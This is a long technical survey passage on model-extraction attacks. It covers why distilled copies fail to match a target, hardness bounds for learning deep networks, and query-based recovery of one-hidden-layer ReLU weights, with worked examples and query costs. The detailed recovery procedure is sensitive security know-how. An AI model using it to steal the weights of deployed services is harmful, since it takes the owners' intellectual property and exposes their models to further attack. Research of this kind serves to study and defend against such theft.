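Training starts from random weights and puts images into batches in random order. Graphics processors add more randomness because they can sum the same numbers in a different order on each run and round the result differently. If two copies trained on the same answers label an input differently, at least one must disagree with the target there. So if the copies disagree on a share q of inputs, their average disagreement with the target is at least q/2.

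Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They trained 90 copies, ten for each combination of three random seeds for the starting weights and three for the batch order. One seed of each kind was the target's own. They compared labels on the test images, on uniformly random images, and on adversarial examples, which are test images with small pixel changes designed to mislead the target.

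| Inputs | Both seeds shared with target | Only batch order shared | Only starting weights shared | Neither shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniformly random images | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Sharing both seeds raised agreement by 5.5 points on random images and 6.5 on adversarial examples, but by only 0.3 on test images. Sharing just one seed didn't raise agreement on any of the three. The models classified about 90% of test images correctly, so agreement of 93% is not much more than accuracy alone would produce.

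The paper attributes the remaining 6.3% disagreement on test images to the graphics processor, since both seeds were fixed. Another possible cause is that the copies trained on the target's answers, while a target normally trains on the true labels. If this one did, the copies were minimising a different loss from the first step and would have reached different weights even on perfectly repeatable hardware. Retraining the target on its original labels with its original seeds would isolate the effect of the hardware, but the paper reports no such run.

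The experiment also doesn't show whether the copies fit their training images poorly or lacked information about the target, because it gives no agreement figures for those images. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% agreement, but this holds at most for their training procedure. In a separate preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST, they reached 95%, and 96.5% when the attacker could also match the target's gradients. Martinelli and colleagues trained wide copies for much longer, and these matched a small network for the same images very closely.

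The copies disagreed with the target mostly on images that were unusual for their class. Nearly all 90 copies agreed with the target on roughly the most typical half of the test images, as ranked by the two best methods for measuring typicality. An attacker could use this by training several copies and distrusting any label on which they differ.

### Copies that don't fit their own training data

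Knowledge distillation trains one network on the scores of another, usually to compress a large model into a small one. Extraction by training uses the same procedure, but a distillation researcher has access to both networks and can run tests that an attacker couldn't.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave many of their copies the same architecture as the target, so a perfect copy was possible. They trained the copies only on the target's scores, without true labels. In many runs they divided the logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax, which makes the scores more even. At τ = 4, the cat photo's scores of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 become 0.444, 0.346 and 0.210, so the less likely classes have more influence on the copy's training. An attacker who sees all the scores can rescale them the same way.

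Distillation worked on an easy task. The target was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image), trained on only 200 handwritten digits. The researchers trained copies on its scores for 60,000 digits and on up to 697,932 images from a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the copies agreed with the target on more than 99% of test digits.

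The second target was ResNet-56, a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The researchers added up to 50,000 synthetic images to the copy's training data. Agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80%, while agreement on the copy's training images fell to 95%.

Other ways of varying the images had a similar effect. When the researchers rotated, flipped or recoloured the training photographs, the copies agreed with their targets on only 80–90% of the altered images. With all three changes combined, a copy of a single ResNet-56 agreed with its target on just 60% of the images used to train the copy. Yet this combination gave better test agreement than some milder changes that the copies fitted more closely. Stanton and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more varied images constrain the copy better but are harder to fit, partly because the target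 spreads its scores more evenly on images outside its own training set.

The researchers also tried to improve agreement with a target made of five averaged ResNet-56 networks. Of the image alterations they tried, blending pairs of images worked best, giving 86% agreement on test data, against 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Random noise and unrelated images lowered agreement. Using a larger copy made little difference, although extra width had helped many of Martinelli and colleagues' small copies succeed where they would otherwise have failed. As a control, the researchers trained copies on the scores of an independent target. These copies often agreed with the first target nearly as well as the copies trained on it, which suggests that much of the agreement came from learning the task.

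To test whether the choice of images caused the disagreement, researchers trained a target model on half of CIFAR-100. Copies trained on the other half agreed with the target more often than copies trained on the target's own half, but even copies trained on both halves agreed with it only about 85% of the time.

### Starting close to the answer

To test the optimisation more directly, Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network. They trained one ResNet-20 to copy another with the same architecture, again on CIFAR-100. They first replaced batch normalisation, a component that stores statistics during training and can make two networks with the same weights give different answers.

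After 300 epochs, the copy agreed with the target on 79% of its training images. After 5,000 epochs, far more than usual, agreement reached 83.3%. Switching to the Adam optimiser reduced agreement. A shortage of equations probably doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. The 50,000 training images give 99 independent scores each, or about 18 for every parameter of a standard ResNet-20, and cropping and flipping add more. The best copy of the Adult network had 20 scores per parameter.

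The researchers then started the copy part of the way towards the target's final weights:

θ_start = λ·θ_target + (1 − λ)·θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or below, training ended at a loss well above the minimum. With λ at 0.375, it reached the minimum, and agreement on the training images jumped to nearly 100%. The same optimiser could therefore reach a near-perfect copy, but only if it started close enough.

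An attacker can't use this trick, because it requires the target's final weights. Knowing only the target's initial weights wouldn't help. Copies trained from those weights averaged 77.1% test agreement, compared with 77.2% for copies trained from random weights.

The result resembles the local minima that Safran and Shamir proved exist for small ReLU networks, but it doesn't prove that the copies were in one, since agreement was still rising slowly after 5,000 epochs. In two-dimensional slices of the loss, the copy and the target lie in separate valleys, but a path between them could exist in other directions. Either way, the copies failed to fit the answers they already had, so more answers alone would not have fixed them.

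### Closer scores, stubborn labels

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show the same gap in other settings. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained copies with the target's architecture on different fractions of its training data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, copies trained on the target's scores classified 60.8% of test images correctly, compared with 35.4% for networks trained on true labels. With all the data, the figures were 76.5% and 74.4%. Gains in accuracy came with gains in agreement with the target more consistently than Stanton and colleagues had found, but agreement never reached 100%.

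Lanzillotta and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations. On images, pairs of inputs with similar representations in the target mostly had similar representations in the copies too, but a comparison of individual units was inconclusive. A copy can apparently learn similar features without reproducing the target's units one by one.

A copy's scores can move much closer to the target's while its labels match only slightly more often. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) includes an experiment that distilled a ResNet-50 into a smaller ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Compared with ordinary training, distillation cut the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0.260 to 0.106. The share of images that the two models labeled differently fell only from 26.4% to 23.5%. When the top two scores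 are almost tied, a small error can change the label.

*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers 30 pairs of networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation brought the copy's probabilities closer to the target's in every pair and more than halved the divergence on average. The shallowest copies moved least toward their targets, so a lack of capacity can also limit agreement.

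*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) compared four pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found about the same label agreement in all of them, whether or not distillation had improved the copy's accuracy. Copies trained to match the target's internal features, which queries do not reveal, came closer to its scores than copies trained on its logits. Since the logits contain all the information in the scores, this too suggests that the gap comes from the fitting rather than from missing information.

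Language models show a similar separation between skill and agreement. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the outputs of larger ones. Small models gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter target on up to 94.5% of the problems in MultiArith and 89.1% in AddSub, both sets of arithmetic word problems. But on MultiArith, the copies that agreed more with their targets tended to solve fewer problems. On the other tasks, the link between agreement and accuracy was mostly weak. Two models can also reach the same final answer by different steps, so comparing only final answers can miss differences in reasoning.

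### What noisy averages cannot reveal

Some networks are hard to copy by gradient descent, whatever the training run. For the squared loss, the target's answers y(x) affect the gradient only through the average of y(x)·∇f(x), where f is the copy and ∇f(x) is the direction in parameter space that raises its output at x. If that average is nearly the same for every possible target, the gradient contains almost no information about which one the attacker is copying.

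The standard example is parity. The target takes 20 bits and outputs whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. There are about a million possible subsets, and any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all inputs, so their labels are uncorrelated. A copy trained by following its average correlation with the target therefore gets no useful signal until it has almost found the right subset. But someone who reads the answers one at a time needs only 20 queries, each setting a different bit to 1 and the rest to 0. Each answer shows whether that bit is in the subset.

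Theorists use the statistical-query model to describe methods that rely on averages. In a statistical query, the learner chooses a function of the input and the label and receives its average over all inputs, with an error up to some tolerance. This differs from a query to the target, which sends it a single input. Estimating an average to within t from the target's answers takes on the order of 1/t² inputs, so a very small tolerance requires a very large number of queries to the target.

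Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2019), in *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks*, proved that deep random networks are hard to learn in this model. Their networks have n inputs of +1 or −1, h layers with random Gaussian weights, and a single output of +1 or −1. Each unit outputs only the sign of its weighted sum.

The proof follows two inputs through the network. If the cosine of the angle between them is c at one layer, its expected value at the next is

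(2/π)·arcsin(c)

If two inputs start with a cosine similarity of 0.9, it falls to about 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two, 0.14 after five and 0.015 after ten. By then the inputs are almost at right angles and their labels are nearly unrelated, so any function the learner picks in advance has almost no correlation with the target. The average squared correlation shrinks roughly as e^(−h), where h is the number of layers, apart from a negligible term.

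The resulting bound has the form

p·m² > e^(ch)

for some constant c > 0. Here p is the number of averages the learner requests, and m is the larger of two quantities: one divided by the tolerance, and one divided by the learner's advantage over guessing. Each extra layer multiplies the right-hand side by a fixed factor. To beat guessing by a fixed margin, the learner must therefore request exponentially many averages or measure them exponentially precisely. Jagielski and colleagues summarise this as a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth.

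Das and colleagues could only conjecture the same for ReLU networks. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale, 2020) proved a version that covers ReLU, tanh and other common activations. This version requires wide random networks that rescale the output of every layer, and the target again returns only a binary label.

Das and colleagues observed the predicted drop in performance as targets got deeper. They generated 10 million labelled examples from random networks with 512 inputs, 50 units per layer and between 2 and 20 layers, and they knew the target's layout when training the copies. The copies ranked positive examples above negative ones almost perfectly for shallow targets, but did no better than chance for deep ones. Sigmoid targets remained easy to learn up to 11 layers, then abruptly became unlearnable. Making the copy twice as wide as the target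 didn't noticeably help.

### Why trained networks may escape the bound

Gradient descent found a trained target's weights from labelled data, so the target isn't random, and the averages must have carried a useful signal for that task. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that practical targets must have some structure that the hardest ones lack, though nobody has fully identified it. This doesn't guarantee full extraction, because a signal strong enough to teach the task may still be too weak to reveal the target's individual mistakes, which distinguish a full copy from a model that is only accurate.

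The theorems also leave out much of what an attacker can do. They assume that the target returns one label, but many services return several precise scores. They also assume that the learner gets averages over a fixed distribution of inputs, although an attacker can choose inputs and examine each answer. Because the bound grows with depth, it places no meaningful limit on extracting a network with one hidden layer.

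Ordinary training also doesn't fit the statistical query model exactly. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that stochastic gradient descent can go beyond statistical queries if it computes gradients precisely enough for the batch size. In principle, it can then imitate any method that learns from individual examples. The proof shows that this is possible for some suitable model, but not that a standard network does it in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the lower bounds apply most directly to gradient descent with deliberately added noise, on a loss averaged over all inputs.

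A target can be hard to learn even without bad local minima. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs step by step through multiplication. These networks can represent parity, which gradient descent can't learn efficiently. Yet the researchers proved that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is global. For parity, they found an extremely flat saddle around a half-learned solution. With 20 inputs, moving a small distance t away from the saddle lowers the loss by at most on the order of t¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰ for t = 0.1.

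### Why the 20-unit copies did better

Tramèr and colleagues' copies of networks with 20 hidden units agreed with their targets on more than 99.9% of inputs. Their experiments differed from the later ones in several ways at once:

| Target | Parameters | Inputs for training the copy | Scores per answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 20 hidden units | 2,225 | 11,125 generated by the attackers | 5 | 99.96% on test records, 99.99% on uniform inputs |
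| LeNet-5, digits | about 60,000 | Up to several hundred thousand characters | 10 | Over 99% on test images |
| Fashion-MNIST network | not stated | Clothing images | not stated | 93.4% on test images, 60.2% on uniform inputs |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | about 860,000 | Photographs and up to 50,000 synthetic images | 100 | Below 80% on test images |

Larger networks are harder to copy, but the number of unknowns doesn't fully explain why. LeNet-5 has about 27 times as many parameters as the Adult network, and its copies still passed 99% agreement. The ResNet-20 copies had almost as many equations per unknown as the best Adult copy, but failed to fit them. ResNet-20 has many layers, and the experiment that started near the target's weights shows that training had trouble finding a solution that certainly existed.

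The choice of inputs probably explains much of the difference on uniform inputs. Clothing images usually have black corners, which reveal little about the weights on those pixels, while a uniformly random image lights up all of them. The 2016 attackers weren't confined to natural records. Beiser and colleagues' results with brightened and darkened digits suggest that better queries can reduce this difference.

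In 2016, copies trained on labels alone did worse than those trained on more detailed answers. But a lack of detail can't explain the low agreement on CIFAR-100, where the copies saw all 100 scores. Having more classes creates more near-ties in which a small error changes the label, and the ResNet-20 targets were right on only about 70% of test images. No experiment has varied size, inputs and answer detail one at a time, so the share of the gap due to each is unknown.

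## Recovering one hidden layer exactly without training

An attacker can recover the hidden weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer without training a copy on its outputs. The network's output is piecewise linear, and the places where its slope changes reveal the hidden weights one unit at a time. Because the method compares individual outputs instead of following the gradient of an averaged loss, it can't get stuck in local minima, and the lower bounds for methods that rely on averages don't apply.

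Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out the idea for attackers who can see the target's gradients. Jagielski and colleagues turned it into a practical attack that needs only ordinary queries. Both look for critical points, which here means inputs at which one ReLU unit switches between off and on. (Some papers use the same term for stationary points of a loss.)

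### One input and one kink

Take a target with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1)

The slope is 0 below x = 0.5 and 6 above it. The kink is where 2x − 1 = 0, and the slope change of 6 is the product of the incoming weight, 2, and the outgoing weight, 3. The individual weights remain unknown because rescaling the unit, for example to 6·max(0, x − 0.5), gives the same function, so the rescaled unit is an equally good copy.

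The attacker also can't tell from the slope change which side of the kink the unit is active on. The function 3·max(0, 1 − 2x) has slope −6 below 0.5 and 0 above it, so its slope also rises by 6 there. With a single unit, the attacker can tell because the unit is inactive on the flat side. In a larger network, the other units add their own slopes to both sides, so the attacker has to determine the active side separately.

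Jagielski and colleagues find a kink without scanning the whole interval. They measure the target's value and slope at each end, extend the two straight lines until they meet, and query the target there. On the interval from 0 to 2, the left line is y = 0 and the right line is y = 6x − 3, so they meet at x = 0.5, y = 0. The target also returns 0 at that point, which confirms the kink. The search takes five queries in total, two close together at each end to get the slopes and one where the lines meet.

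If the interval contains more than one kink, the check normally fails. Adding max(0, x − 1) to the target changes the right line to y = 7x − 4, which meets the left line at x ≈ 0.57. Both lines equal 0 there, but the target returns about 0.43. The attacker then halves the interval and tries again. Ordinary binary search needs about one step per bit of precision, while this method locates an isolated kink to more than 20 bits with a fixed number of queries. Carlini and colleagues point out that several kinks could pass the check by coincidence, but report that this doesn't happen in practice.

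### From kinks to weights

With d inputs and h hidden units, one output of the network is

f(x) = β + Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and β is the output bias. The attacker recovers these in four steps.

The attacker searches for critical points along a random line by querying points of the form u + tv, where u and v are random vectors. The input to unit j is then (wⱼ·u + bⱼ) + t(wⱼ·v), which is zero for exactly one value of t unless wⱼ·v = 0. That almost never happens when v is random, so a long enough line crosses a critical point of every unit. For a layer of h units, Jagielski and colleagues let t run from −h² to h². According to Milli and colleagues' analysis, if the units have no biases, the chance that this range misses at least one unit's critical point is at most 2/(πh), or about 2% for 32 units.

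**Measure the slope change in each input direction.** Let x\* be a critical point of unit j. For a small enough step ε, no other unit switches nearby, so the others contribute only a linear function. That part cancels in the following difference, for any direction q:

S(q) = [f(x\* + εq) − 2f(x\*) + f(x\* − εq)] / ε = aⱼ·|wⱼ·q|

Moving along the i-th input alone gives a slope change of aⱼ·|wⱼᵢ|. Dividing by the result for the first input removes aⱼ and leaves the ratio of the two weights' sizes. Moving along both inputs at once shows whether the weights have the same sign, because the two slope changes add up if they do and partly cancel if they don't. The attacker should avoid dividing by a weight close to zero, which would magnify the rounding errors in all the other ratios.

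As an example, consider the two-input target

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₂)

The point (2.5, 1) is a critical point of the first unit, and the target returns 1 there. With ε = 0.1, the attacker gets:

| Direction q | f(x\* + εq) | f(x\* − εq) | S(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 12 |
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The second weight is twice the first in magnitude. The combined result is 12 − 6 rather than 12 + 6, so the weights have opposite signs and the unit's weight vector is a multiple of (1, −2). The unit's input is zero at (2.5, 1), so with weights scaled to (1, −2), 2.5 − 2 + b = 0 and the bias b is −0.5. The unit switches where x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 = 0. The same measurements at a critical point of the second unit show that it switches where x₂ = 0.

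To determine on which side of its boundary each unit turns on, the attacker looks for a point where every unit's input is zero, and for directions that each change only one unit's input. These exist if the weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as hidden units. In the example, the point is (0.5, 0), and moving along (1, 0) changes only the first unit's input. The target returns 0 at (0.5, 0), 6 at (1.5, 0) and 0 at (−0.5, 0), so the first unit is on where x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is positive. Moving along (2, 1) changes only the second unit's input. The target returns 1 at (2.5, 1) and 0 at (−1.5, −1), so that unit is on where x₂ is positive.

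**Solve the last layer.** The attacker can now compute every hidden unit's output for any input. The target's output is a weighted sum of these plus a bias, so h + 1 suitable queries determine the outgoing weights by least squares. With several classes, the same queries serve for all of them, because each answer includes every logit. The queries already made in the example give

6·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5) + max(0, x₂)

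This equals the target at every input, although the first unit's weights have a different scale. The method finds the hidden weights, the source of non-convexity in training, without fitting them, so the only remaining fit is a convex least-squares problem.

An attacker who wants only the function could skip the third step. A reversed unit differs from the correct one only by a linear function of the input, as in Safran and Shamir's local minima. The attacker can therefore choose every sign arbitrarily, then use d + 1 more queries to find the linear function missing from the sum. This works even if the network has more hidden units than inputs.

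Later attacks build on the same measurements. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) also begins by searching along a line for critical points and measuring the slope change at each one.

### How many queries the method needs

The second step accounts for most of the queries. The formula for S(q) takes two new queries per direction, and the attacker needs d single directions and d − 1 combined ones. With the query at x\* itself, this comes to 4d − 1 queries per unit, or 3,135 for an image of 784 pixels. Jagielski and colleagues count the whole attack as follows:

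| Step | Order of queries |
|---|---|
| Search for critical points | h log h |
| Weight ratios and their relative signs | dh |
| Sign of each unit | h |
| Last layer | h, or none if earlier queries suffice |

If there are more inputs than hidden units, log h is much smaller than d, so the total is O(dh). Milli and colleagues' version for ordinary queries needs O(dh log(h/δ)), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Their search uses d queries at every step to estimate the full gradient. Jagielski and colleagues measure only the slope along the line while searching, so the logarithm multiplies h instead of dh.

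They also argue that any method needs Ω(dh) queries, meaning at least some constant times dh, because the first layer alone has dh weights. For a single-output target, h(d + 1) + 1 unknowns remain after removing the free scale of each unit. With fewer answers than that, an attacker can generally change the function slightly without changing any answer. When each answer contains c logits, counting alone gives a bound up to c times lower, but it still grows with dh if c is fixed.

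In exact arithmetic, an attacker can recover the function of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with close to the single-output limit of about one query per unknown, much as with logistic regression. A line that crosses h critical points passes through h + 1 linear regions. In each region, d + 1 queries determine the linear function, and the difference between two neighbouring regions gives the weights and bias of the unit that switched, up to scale and sign. For 784 inputs and 16 hidden units, this takes 13,345 queries plus the search, compared with a minimum of 12,561. Practical attacks use more queries, mainly because computers round their results.

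### Results on trained networks

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on networks they had trained on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, five of each size. The targets returned logits as 64-bit numbers. The table shows agreement on the 10,000 MNIST test images, and its last column is for a hybrid method that adds some training.

| Parameters | Queries | Direct recovery | Hybrid |
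|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 2^17.2 (151,000) | 100% | – |
| 25,000 | 2^18.2 (301,000) | 100% | – |
| 50,000 | 2^19.2 (602,000) | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 2^20.2 (1.2 million) | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | 2^21.2 (2.4 million) | – | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | 2^22.2 (4.8 million) | – | 99.31% |

The extraction took about 12 queries per parameter at every size. The recovered first-layer weights were accurate to 23 bits on average. Adversarial examples made with the hybrid copies always fooled the targets too.

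On CIFAR-10, directly recovered copies agreed with their targets on all test images when the target had fewer than 200,000 parameters, and on more than 99% when it was larger. The smallest target classified 29% of test images correctly, so a copy that had only learned the task would disagree with it most of the time. This agreement must therefore come from recovering the target itself.

Direct recovery doesn't take fewer queries than training. Tramèr and colleagues trained with about five queries per unknown to reach near-complete agreement, and Beiser and colleagues used fewer than one. Their targets differed from the ones here, so the comparison is rough. The advantage of direct recovery is that it doesn't depend on a lucky starting point or on hours of training that might get stuck.

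### Repairing rare errors by training

Agreement fell as the networks grew because of occasional bad measurements. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was significantly wrong, and each of these errors spoiled one weight. At that rate, a network with 12,500 parameters has about one bad weight and a network with 100,000 has about ten. Most of the damage comes from the unit's bias, which the attacker calculates using the bad weight. A wrong bias affects the unit on every input, whereas a wrong weight matters only when its own input is non-zero.

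The hybrid method keeps the recovered first-layer weights Ŵ₁ fixed and trains the rest. It minimises the average size of

f(x) − [W₂·max(0, Ŵ₁x + b̂₁ + r) + b₂]

over the bias corrections r, the outgoing weights W₂ and the output biases b₂. For 128 hidden units and ten classes, this leaves 1,418 of 101,770 parameters to train, or 1.4%. Without the corrections r, the problem would be a convex linear regression. Including them makes it non-convex again, but most of the recovered biases are already right, so training starts close to a solution, which also helped in Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment.

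Jagielski and colleagues also describe a 128-unit copy whose agreement rose from 80% to 99.75% with this method. A 128-unit MNIST network has about 100,000 parameters, but a copy at 80% can't be one of five that average 99.98%, so the example probably comes from a different set of runs.

### Errors in the eighth decimal place

Carlini and colleagues later made the method far more precise. Measuring slopes with small steps loses precision because subtracting two nearly equal outputs leaves few reliable digits. They therefore use the slopes only for a first estimate of a unit's weights. From this estimate they predict many points on the unit's boundary, correct each one by a short search on the real target, and solve w·x + b = 0 for all the points together. This reduced the relative error in the weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better, because the position of a kink is easier to measure precisely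 than a slope.

Some searches land on the boundary of a different unit, which would distort an ordinary least-squares solution. The extraction therefore uses a more robust method and keeps the original estimate if the refinement fails.

They tested the attack on single-output networks with 784 inputs, and compared it with Jagielski and colleagues' method on the same architectures:

| Hidden units | Method | Queries | Output error on all but a billionth of inputs | Worst-case output error | Largest weight error |
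|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 9.2 | 23 | 0.31 |
| 32 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^19.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 128 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 28 | 34 | 0.29 |
| 128 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^21.5 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Extracting the 128-unit target took 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million), or roughly 30 for each of its 100,480 parameters. The worst-case error is at most 2^−24.7. The hundredfold saving in queries over earlier work reported in the paper's abstract applies to deeper networks. With one hidden layer, the newer attack used between two and two and a half times as many queries as the older one, probably in large part because of the refinement step.

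An output error of 28 seems hard to square with 99.98% label agreement. But agreement is a share of typical images, while the columns for error show extreme cases, and a single bad weight is enough to produce them. The inputs also differ. The paper's results section describes a ball of radius 784 around the origin, large enough to include both sides of every unit's boundary. A random point in this ball has coordinates of around 28, so an error of 0.29 in one weight shifts the unit's input by about 8. With a pixel between 0 and 1, the shift is at most 0.29. (The paper's introduction instead gives the range 0 to 1 for every input, which would make errors this large harder to explain.)

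Comparing labels also misses many output errors, because an error changes the label only if it is large enough to move another class into first place. Finally, the two papers measured different copies, since the 99.98% comes from networks with ten classes and the output errors come from networks with a single output.

### Networks built to resist extraction

No attack can recover every network efficiently, as Jagielski and colleagues' worst-case networks show. These combine several triangular bumps, or tents, each made of three ReLU units. A tent rises from zero at a to a peak at the midpoint m and returns to zero at b:

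T(x) = max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − m) + max(0, x − b)

Use k features, with one tent for each, scaled to a height of 1, and combine them as

f(x) = max(0, T₁(x₁) + … + Tₖ(xₖ) − (k − 1))

Each tent is at most 1, so the sum exceeds k − 1 only if all k tents are above zero. This means the output is non-zero only inside one small box. If each feature can take p values, there are p^k possible boxes, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so in the worst case the attacker needs on the order of p^k queries. For 8-bit pixels and k = 10, the network has only 30 tent units, but p^k is 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a million queries per second, this would take 38 billion years.

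The construction applies a ReLU to its output, but the networks in the recovery experiments don't. Without that ReLU, the attacker could vary one feature at a time and find each tent separately, with at most 256 × 10 = 2,560 queries. So the p^k bound isn't evidence that a network with one hidden layer and a linear output can be exponentially hard to extract in this way.

A feature of such a network can still be hard to find if it is narrow. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example of a single tent-shaped bump of width δ on a line. The slope is zero everywhere outside the bump, so comparing slopes does not show which half of the line to search. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/δ queries, and δ can be arbitrarily small.

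Jagielski and colleagues also prove that testing whether two known networks are equivalent is NP-hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. Each input is 0 or 1, indicating whether a number is included. One network always returns zero. The other adds up the included numbers and applies a narrow tent function centred on the required total, so the networks differ on an input exactly when its included numbers add up to that total.

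If the numbers are 7, 11 and 19 and the total is 26, the second network is non-zero at (1, 0, 1), because 7 + 19 = 26. If the total is 25, no subset of the numbers adds up to it, so the two networks agree on all eight possible inputs. A fast test of whether any two networks are equivalent would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

This hardness depends on the inputs being 0 or 1. If inputs can be any real numbers, two known networks with one hidden layer each are easy to compare. They compute the same function only if their slope changes match at every boundary and their remaining linear parts are the same.

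### What practical attacks take for granted

Jagielski and colleagues accept that an efficient attack must make assumptions that exclude such networks. Their attack requires linearly independent weight vectors, and their targets had at least 100 more inputs than hidden units, which makes dependence very unlikely. It also requires that critical points be far enough apart on the line for the search to separate them. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, that all hidden units are ReLUs, and that the target accepts arbitrary inputs and returns its raw output in 64-bit precision.

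The condition on inputs matters for a real service. With 128 hidden units, the search runs to t = 16,384, far outside the range of pixel values, so a service that accepts only values from 0 to 1 could put some critical points out of reach. But a unit that never switches between active and inactive on the permitted inputs contributes only a linear function over them. An attacker could account for that function without finding the unit's boundary, and the copy would still be right on every input the service accepts.

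The experiments suggest that networks trained on ordinary data usually meet the conditions on weights, at least for small image classifiers with up to 512 hidden units. An attacker who knows the hidden width can also notice some failures, because in those cases the search finds too few critical points.

### Guarantees for whole classes of networks

Milli and colleagues proved that their method works for any ReLU network with one hidden layer of h units, no biases, and linearly independent weight vectors. If each answer includes the gradient with respect to the input, O(h log(h/δ)) queries recover the function exactly with probability 1 − δ. The input dimension d doesn't appear in the bound because each gradient contains d numbers. Services may reveal gradients when they explain a prediction by showing which pixels mattered most. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use such explanations,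 still cites this result.

The method determines the signs differently from Jagielski and colleagues' attack. It assigns an unknown coefficient to each of the two possible orientations of every unit, which gives 2h unknowns. It then queries h suitable points within one linear region, along with their negatives, and solves the resulting 2h linear equations. The correct orientation of each unit gets a coefficient of 1 or −1, and the wrong one gets 0.

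This guarantee covers the targets on which Safran and Shamir showed that gradient descent gets stuck. The units in these targets have no biases, and their weight vectors are linearly independent because they are at right angles. In exact arithmetic, Milli and colleagues' version for ordinary queries recovers these targets with high probability from a finite number of answers, so the fitting method was the obstacle for the trained copies.

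In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) later replaced linear independence with a milder condition that the weights are in general position, meaning that they avoid certain special arrangements. Their algorithm for one hidden layer runs in polynomial time, and they extend the approach to many networks with two hidden layers.

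Chen, Klivans and Meka gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for extracting any network with one hidden ReLU layer, including those with biases and more units than inputs. It gives up exact recovery, which no fixed number of queries can guarantee if two units may be arbitrarily similar. The copy it produces has an average squared error of at most ε on standard Gaussian inputs. The number of queries grows polynomially with the numbers of inputs and hidden units, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε.

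Their algorithm divides a random line into equal intervals and estimates the target's linear function at the middle of each. The differences between these estimates serve as candidate hidden units. If two boundaries are far apart, the differences isolate them. The researchers prove that if many similar units switch close together, a much smaller set can approximate the whole group. A linear regression then finds the candidates' outgoing weights, so the only fit is convex, as in the exact attacks.

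The dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable, because missing a narrow tent can cause a noticeable average error, and finding it can still take many queries. When the paper appeared in 2021, no known polynomial-time algorithm could learn these networks from random examples without further assumptions, and several lower bounds suggested that none exists. Being able to choose inputs may therefore make a hard learning problem tractable.

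### Using every output at once

Carlini and colleagues' attack uses one output, but a classifier returns a logit for every class. Abad and colleagues (2026) use them all. On each side of a unit's boundary, they measure the full matrix of slopes, with one row per class and one column per input. When a single unit switches, the difference between the two matrices is its list of outgoing weights multiplied by its list of incoming weights. For incoming weights (2, −4) and outgoing weights (3, −1, 2), the difference is:

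| Class | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −12 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | −8 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, −2), so each class gives a separate estimate of the same direction. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that best fits all the rows. The columns are all multiples of (3, −1, 2), which gives the outgoing weights up to scale.

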